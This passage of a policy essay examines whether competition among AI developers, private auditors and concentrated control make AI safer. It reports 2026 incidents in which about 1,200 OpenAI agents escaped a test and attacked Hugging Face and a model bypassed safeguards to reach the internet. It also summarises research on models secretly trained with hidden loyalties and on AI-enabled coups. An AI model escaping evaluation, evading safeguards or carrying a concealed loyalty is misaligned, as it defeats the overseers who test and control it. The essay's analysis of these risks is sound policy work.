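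In Gan's calculations, two labs take about 28 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. A rule shared by all the labs stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so they are not findings. The common rule would also leave only 0.06% of computing power for research into new capabilities, which is close to a ban. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. The more useful result is that a lab that slows down alone gains much less safety than all the labs gain under the same limit, because its rivals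 slow down only partly.

None of these labs wins customers by being careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk from cutting corners falls on the firm that cuts them, which still gives firms a private reason for caution. That assumption holds for a developer whose model leaks a client's files, but it may not hold for one whose model helps a stranger make a weapon.

### Staff who can leave

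Rivalry can also weaken the people inside a company who have the authority to stop it. In 2023 a charity's board controlled OpenAI's business and owed its duty to the charity's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft soon offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

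The board always had the legal power to dismiss him. But the employees had somewhere better to go, and if they left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. In Clark and colleagues' game, a threat to leave succeeds under these two conditions. The employees also had a financial motive, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The episode is weaker evidence about disputes over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might keep more of its employees, though it would have to expect the same threat.

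### A pledge that depended on the competition

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for its safeguards and reports on risk. The policy took effect the same day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military uses, but the pledge wasn't part of that dispute.

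This is close to how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable models. Gan's result about one lab's restraint supports this. But Dario Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader will seldom apply. The old promise would have bound the company even when keeping it risked losing ground to rivals.

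### The pauses of 2026

Developers have nevertheless slowed down. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its model during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training. In September, it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said this second pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

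Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

Competition did not prevent these pauses, but most of them followed accidents that had embarrassed the companies or exposed them to investigation. They fit a model in which a firm suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. They are weaker evidence of how competing firms handle dangers that haven't yet caused an accident.

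On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others would follow. The company is also trying out a 14-day ban on using a new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities.

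The delay is short compared with the time the company has saved by speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress that took a year at the old pace would now take six months, or about seven and a half months with the delay.

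Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show how Google will respond to it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The rise may have had little to do with safety. The shares had fallen the week before, and Amodei's essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell on that news.

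### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic has long argued that a cautious company has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise less cautious ones will set the standards. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) describes this as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer can publish its practices and hire the best safety researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*).

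His argument works best for dangers to the buyer. If an AI agent deletes a company's accounts, the company will look for another supplier and tell others why. The argument doesn't cover outsiders, such as people whom customers depict in fake sexual images. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a developer has tested a model well. They can't judge a new medicine either, but there they can rely on a regulator's approval and the maker's liability.

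A reputation for safety may also attract investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the large developers keep money from smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet (Times Leader). A developer can earn such a reputation by building better safeguards, or merely by talking about danger more than its rivals do.

### Calls for a common limit

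*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that companies in a race can all end up investing less in safety than they would like. Governments that weaken their rules to keep up with each other have a similar problem. Companies in this position should want a limit that binds them all, and in 2026 many people in the industry asked for one.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July urging the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

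On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside developers with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would later seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*). TechRadar pointed out that none of them had named a model whose release would be delayed as a result.

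The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. It commits the companies to internal controls and audits, but it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still improve safeguards at a given speed. But in the model, labs that put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5% also raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

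On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for binding rules on companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and again before using or releasing it, and to accept outside tests and resident evaluators. The government could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to help improve its successors.

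Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI also asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones.

### Would common rules protect the largest firms?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with the same commercial interests shouldn't write the rules.

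It is reasonable to worry that any rule with a fixed cost will burden small developers more than large ones. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion, but 10% from one with $100 million. Amodei's proposals would exempt small firms far from the frontier, but not a start-up that gets close to it.

His waiting period is different because it would mainly delay whoever had just built the most capable model. A follower could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. But a limit on everyone's speed would help today's leading companies if it gave their rivals fewer chances to overtake them.

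A rule that serves the interests of incumbents can still be a good one. If Gan and Armstrong et al. are right that additional competitors usually increase the danger, a rule that kept firms out could enrich the incumbents and also make a disaster less likely. Customers would face higher prices and have fewer suppliers to switch to.

### What rivals may agree on

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal without weighing the reasons for them. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

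Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The table shows how American law would probably treat some forms of cooperation:

| What developers do | Probable treatment |
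|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| They share technical information about attacks and flaws | Generally lawful |
| They pay for joint safety research but set their own release dates | Courts would weigh benefits and harms |
| They agree to delay models or limit training | Possibly illegal whatever the reason |
| They ask Congress together for a law | Generally lawful |
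| They obey a law that limits them all | Lawful |

The second row is based largely on a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors would have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

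Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, went further and argued that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe.

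Competition law can also protect safeguards. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks AI developers could face a similar charge if they agreed not to adopt a safety measure.

### When rivalry helps and when it hurts

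Rivalry gives a developer reason to improve a safeguard when customers can see the difference and would be harmed without it. It does less damage to safeguards when an accident would soon hurt the company responsible, as the pauses after the Hugging Face attack suggest, or when the leader is far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead. Rivals that can observe each other's progress may also hold back together without an agreement, though Fudenberg and Koh expect this only when the rivals think the danger is serious.

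Developers have the most reason to cut a safeguard when it delays them by months and mainly protects outsiders, especially if their rivals are close behind and can hide what they are doing. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company may accept a delay anyway, but Anthropic chose the length itself and can end the delay when it likes. Lawmakers could therefore rely largely on competition and ordinary liability to deal with an assistant that keeps deleting its customers' files, but they have much less reason to rely on competition to determine how long a developer studies a new model before using it to build the next one.

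## Can competing auditors and private regulators be trusted?

If competition can't determine how long a developer studies a new model, someone outside the company has to check. A government agency could do this, but agencies struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and a developer can't escape an abusive agency without leaving the jurisdiction. Some writers therefore propose private overseers that compete for developers' business.

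### A market for regulators

The best-known proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such overseers would oversee. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants and states it as a number or a principle. For banks, it might be a minimum level of access to credit for consumers.
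2. Private organisations, some of them non-profits, apply for a licence to regulate. They have to show that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Each company in the industry must buy regulation from one of the licensed organisations, but it can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The government keeps measuring the outcomes and auditing the private regulators. If one of them fails, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

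For example, one regulator of self-driving cars might demand the cars' driving data and use machine learning to find behaviour that makes accidents likely. Another might test the cars on a track. The government would hold both regulators to the same accident rate. If one method is cheaper and works as well, carmakers will move to the regulator that uses it, so officials don't have to know in advance which method is better.

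The idea that people might choose their overseers goes back at least to the 1990s, when the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions". Each would do one job, such as running schools or supplying water, over whatever area suited that job, and would tax its members to pay for it. A town could belong to one jurisdiction for schools and another for policing, and could leave either for a rival. Members would also vote, so they could influence a jurisdiction as well as leave it.

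Regulatory markets, like competing jurisdictions, include a right to switch, but they give it to the developers being regulated. When a town joins a school jurisdiction, the parents who live there are affected by the choice because their children attend its schools. A developer's choice of regulator also affects everyone its models might harm, and those people can influence it only through the government that licenses the regulators.

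Under a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, AI developers could choose to be certified by a private body authorised by the government. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has also made a case for private AI governance. Supporters generally expect it to be quicker and more expert than a ministry. A private body can match the salaries that developers pay and rewrite a test within weeks of a new model's release, whereas late technical standards were one reason the EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems.

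### Losing a client for being strict

Under these proposals, an overseer that leaks a developer's secrets or takes six months over a two-week test will lose clients to a better one. But an overseer that finds real faults may also lose clients. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep it honest, but how well that works depends on how often the government would catch an undeserved pass.

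Suppose an auditor has *n* clients, each worth the same in future fees, and one of them has failed its audit. If the auditor reports this, that client leaves and *n* − 1 remain. If it reports a pass instead, it keeps them all unless the government finds out, which happens with probability *q* and costs the auditor its licence and every client. Honesty pays better when

n − 1 > (1 − q)n, or q > 1/n.

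An auditor with 20 clients will be honest if the chance of detection is above 5%, but one with two clients will be honest only if the chance is above 50%. There are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them will have few clients and a strong temptation to please each one. If a strict report would also drive away other clients, the chance of detection has to be higher still. A large accounting firm has more to lose, but only if a false AI audit would also endanger its other business.

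The government can also reward private regulators for the wrong thing. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies and private regulators that adapt to each other, with a government setting the regulators' incentives. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. If a regulator checks carefully, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and isn't paid. It then stops checking carefully, and the companies become reckless again. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss a danger they should have found, but the government then needs a way to discover what they missed.

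A strict auditor can still attract clients if the people who rely on its reports want it to be strict. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) reports that an insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. Insurers pay for fire damage, so they have reason to prefer a strict laboratory, and a manufacturer gains little from a certificate that insurers don't trust. This works less well for an AI model that might help somebody make a weapon, because the likely victims don't buy the model or insure its developer.

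### When polluting plants chose their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each of the plants discussed here chooses and pays a private firm to do the audit. The system has safeguards on paper. Auditors need technical qualifications, a team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The state's pollution board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

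In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how well third-party pollution audits worked. A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

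The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Working with the pollution board, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
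- Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, presumably because the pollution board was less likely to question them than readings far below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

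Pollution also fell, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audit, so this result doesn't depend on the auditors' figures. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Truthful audits would have had less effect if the board had ignored them.

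Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Much of the dishonesty therefore came from the arrangement rather than from a few bad firms. Auditors still competed under the new system, since more applied than the researchers needed, but they no longer had to please the plants to get work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it is assigned, unless someone repeats the readings. And if plants could choose, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract business, even with some checks. Auditing an AI model also differs from auditing a factory, because two people can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but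 experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

Credit ratings show a similar problem in a richer market. A rating agency tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The two sets of ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. More competition doesn't necessarily help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

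### Who hires the auditor in Illinois and California?

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat:

| System | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution board, mostly as a formality | The plant; the board can strike it off |
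| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | Not the plant; the board can strike it off |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody has a duty to | The developer, by hiring another; the Act gives the state no such power |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may | State agency reviews qualifications and methods | The developer; the agency can suspend or end its designation |
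| California, AB 1405 | The client, from a state registry | Normally the client | State agency may investigate complaints | The client; the agency can remove it from the registry |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of these AI laws that requires developers to be audited. It covers developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not require audits.

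In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and sets the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, so a developer with undemanding thresholds could meet them and get a clean report. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the required outcome instead.

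The Act has some protections against corrupt audits. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Outsiders may notice the change, because the developer has to publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days. The state also gets a redacted copy, but it doesn't have to repeat any of the auditor's work.

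The Act also does not say who is qualified to audit. The Korea Times points out that the Act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. The writers run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a new profession, but they describe a real difficulty. Large accounting firms know how to audit but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist testing laboratories have that experience, but many have research relationships with the developers they would audit.

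Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that must be audited. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that passes a developer it should have failed, though the auditor could face action under other laws.

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the one described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 auditors must join a public registry before selling audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They can't check their own work or assign anyone who helped run the audited system for the client in the past year. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the registry after letting it respond. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's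 rules instead, and their existing board investigates complaints against them.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends. The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to show it to the state.

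The other law, SB 813, comes closer to the licensing step of a regulatory market. By 2028 a state agency has to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. These organizations will report yearly on their methods and funding. But no developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

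CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also records an earlier version that would have given developers more reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This presumption resembles Ball's proposal, and it would also have given developers a reason to look for the easiest certifier, to the disadvantage of people with a claim against them. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard but doesn't have to accept it as proof.

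Illinois requires developers to be audited but does not license auditors, while California will designate auditors but does not require developers to hire them. A developer could choose a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. The auditor would then risk its standing in California if it filed a false report in Illinois. Neither state requires this, and a developer that wanted an easy audit would have no reason to do it.

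### Drawing auditors by lot

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system without building a large agency. The Act already makes large frontier developers share the cost of administering it. With an amendment, the state could collect audit fees in the same way, draw each developer's auditor by lot from a qualified pool, and pay another body to repeat some of the tests. If an auditor had falsified three results and the other body had a 20% chance of repeating each test, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detection had to be slightly higher than that to keep an auditor with two clients honest. But if the developer can't replace the auditor for being strict, a much smaller chance should be enough.

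If a lottery assigned auditors, a developer couldn't switch away from a bad one. It would need a quick way to complain to the state or a court if, for example, the auditor passed its trade secrets to a competitor. Letting the developer reject any auditor it disliked would in effect let it choose its own again. A lottery would, however, stop an official who resents the developer's public criticism from choosing a hostile auditor for it.

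The small number of qualified auditors is a harder problem. If only three firms were in the pool, a developer would draw each about once every three years and could try to win over all three with the prospect of consulting work. Their staff might also hope for jobs at the developer, which usually pays better. Illinois would need to restrict both consulting and hiring for some time after an audit, as California's lawmakers first proposed for hiring.

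## Is power over AI safer in many hands or in one?

A lottery for auditors, a minimum tax and a federal floor for AI rules all stop companies from switching to a weaker overseer, but they also give more power to whoever runs the common scheme. Some writers would go much further and put advanced AI under one national project or a world authority. Others think people are safer if no single body controls all advanced AI.

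The two camps are often answering different questions. One is how many bodies should build the most capable AI, and the other is how many should oversee it. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, but dozens of national authorities decide whether those planes may fly. For AI, the possible combinations look like this:

| | One overseer | Several overseers |
|---|---|---|
| One builder | A national project that answers only to the president | A joint project in which each member government can block a decision |
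| Several builders | Private developers who all need a licence from one world agency | Today's developers, under the laws and courts of several countries |

Racing among AI developers is a reason to have fewer of them or to give them a common overseer, and an overseer might slow the race without merging the developers. The fear of a dictator applies most to a national project that answers only to the president, because the same few people would own the strongest AI and decide how to use it.

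### A ruler who needs fewer people

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay for it all, and any of these people can refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways this might happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computers and develop weapons.

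Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of stopping it by refusing. If they decide independently, the coup succeeds 0.7% of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, it succeeds 82% of the time. The first figure is too low because real soldiers watch each other and often join whichever side seems to be winning. But fewer participants still means fewer chances for somebody to refuse or warn the public.

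The same change weakens the threat to emigrate. In the game between a citizen and a state, the state gives way only if her staying is worth more to it than what it took from her (L > 1). Suppose L is 3, and all of it comes from work that she does and the state taxes. If AI can replace a share *a* of that work,

L = 3(1 − a).

She keeps her protection until *a* reaches two-thirds, then loses all of it, even though she is as free to leave as before. A government could therefore automate half its economy without treating anyone worse, and this would be little evidence of how it will treat people later.

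Rulers depend on people for more than economic output. A pensioner may produce nothing, but politicians still want her vote. That vote protects her only while someone is willing to remove a president who loses an election, and that person may be a soldier or official whom AI could replace.

Rulers would still depend on whoever supplies the AI, the chips and the electricity. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armed forces buy AI from more than one developer, so that one model with a secret loyalty can't control all their weapons. But as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, having several suppliers also makes one developer's refusal a weaker check on an abusive government.

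The coup analysis is a forecast, and its more extreme cases assume AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. But a government would have to adopt safeguards before it had such AI, while people could still refuse to take part in abuses.

### A world with nowhere to go

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether a totalitarian government could last a thousand years. In excerpts from a draft on the economics blog Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

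Caplan thought the short lives of totalitarian regimes might have been an accident. A totalitarian state lasts if its leaders keep finding successors who believe in it. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose those successors to foreign influences, which can destroy their belief. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders completely. He therefore considered any movement towards world government the great political danger.

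Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, according to a later Econlib (2008) post. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using what it describes as a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure can settle much, since Caplan admitted that his involved guesswork, and he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

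North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan's theory. Its rulers have twice passed power from father to son, despite having a rich and free neighbour that speaks the same language. The country fell far behind, as Caplan would expect, but its rulers stayed in power by closing the border and building nuclear weapons. So free rivals don't always bring down a totalitarian state, though they do give the few people who escape somewhere to go.

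AI could help a dictatorship survive succession, a prospect Caplan called the great technological danger. A dictator's human officials have opinions of their own and may want his job. If he trained AI officials to follow his instructions, they could keep following them after his death.

A world government could also be harmful without being totalitarian. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who supports globalisation, objects that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet". He also expects voters to know even less about a world government's conduct than they know about their own government's. They would have no other government to compare it with, so they would lose yardstick competition as well as exit.

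Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's blog, replied that would-be dictators often justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. Without neighbours to arm against, it would also avoid an expense that Europe's kings faced. But a ruler can invent enemies at home, as Stalin did, and fear of AI might serve just as well.

### The case for a common authority

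James Hughes, a longtime supporter of world government, argued in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008) that people who worry about the risks of government should also worry about the risks of anarchy. The historian Michael Bess counts AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics among the dangers that need global solutions.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) begins with a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic. If one country lets anyone do such work, people in every other country share the danger, and they can't avoid it by moving.

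The need for a common authority depends on why developers fail to follow a safe practice. If they all want a standard for reporting flaws and merely disagree about its wording, a professional body can settle it. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. But professional rules mostly restrain people who care about their standing in the profession. When each company or state can gain money or military power by breaking a rule, somebody has to enforce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI will mostly be of this second kind, and they see four possible arrangements for the military side of it:

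| Arrangement | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | States stop the technology from spreading and agree on how those who have it may use it | It leaves the leading states free to race |
| Caps or verification | States or international inspectors supervise AI development in every country | Great powers may refuse inspectors |
| International monopoly | A single organisation controls the most advanced AI | States give up some sovereignty |
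| Hegemony | One state or company gets too far ahead for others to catch up | Nobody else can restrain it |

Only non-proliferation has a strong precedent, in nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A 1987 treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side inspect the other's missile sites, but it covered only missiles launched from land, so both sides could keep similar ones on ships and aircraft. AI may also be harder to inspect than missiles. Counting warheads doesn't make them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows how it works.

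An international AI monopoly might need less inspection if it had a very large lead, because a state that cheated would need years to catch up and other states would have time to notice. But the same lead would make the monopoly dangerous if the wrong people gained control of it.

The United States and China are far from creating any such authority. In September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, their governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about advanced AI. The channel and the dialogue may help one government warn the other, but neither creates a body that can inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

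Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a reason to leave AI development to companies for as long as possible. Governments break treaties fairly often, but companies have to obey the law wherever they do business, and even a country with no leading developer of its own can fine a foreign one. If the United States took over its developers, Europe could no longer fine them as it fines Google and would have to negotiate with the US government instead.

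### One Western project or several

In the United States and allied countries, the debate is mostly over whether to merge the leading developers into one government-backed project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares merging them with keeping several projects.

A merger would end racing between Western companies. The benefit might be modest, since regulation could also slow separate companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. A merger would also remove the reasons separate companies have to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

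The effect on China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead and then use some of it to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of new ones. A government that had merged its developers to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

It is also unclear whether a single project would protect its models from theft better than several would. It would have fewer computer systems to protect and more money to protect them, whereas if several projects had equally good models, spies could steal from the least secure. But spies would try harder to get into a single project, and a very large one would have more staff and buildings to watch.

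Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Today, if a developer trained a secret loyalty into its model, experts at a rival might find it. Competition also makes companies sell good models cheaply to everyone else, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. The White House would also be more closely involved in a single project, because a president would have more time to supervise it than to supervise each of several.

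They conclude that nobody should be confident a merger would be good, and that it would probably do more harm than good because of the danger of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. Their view depends partly on their estimate that there is less than a 10% chance that AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, which is lower than many of their colleagues believe. Someone who put the chance at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for even a small improvement in safety. Both also worked on the coup analysis, so the two publications aren't independent evidence.

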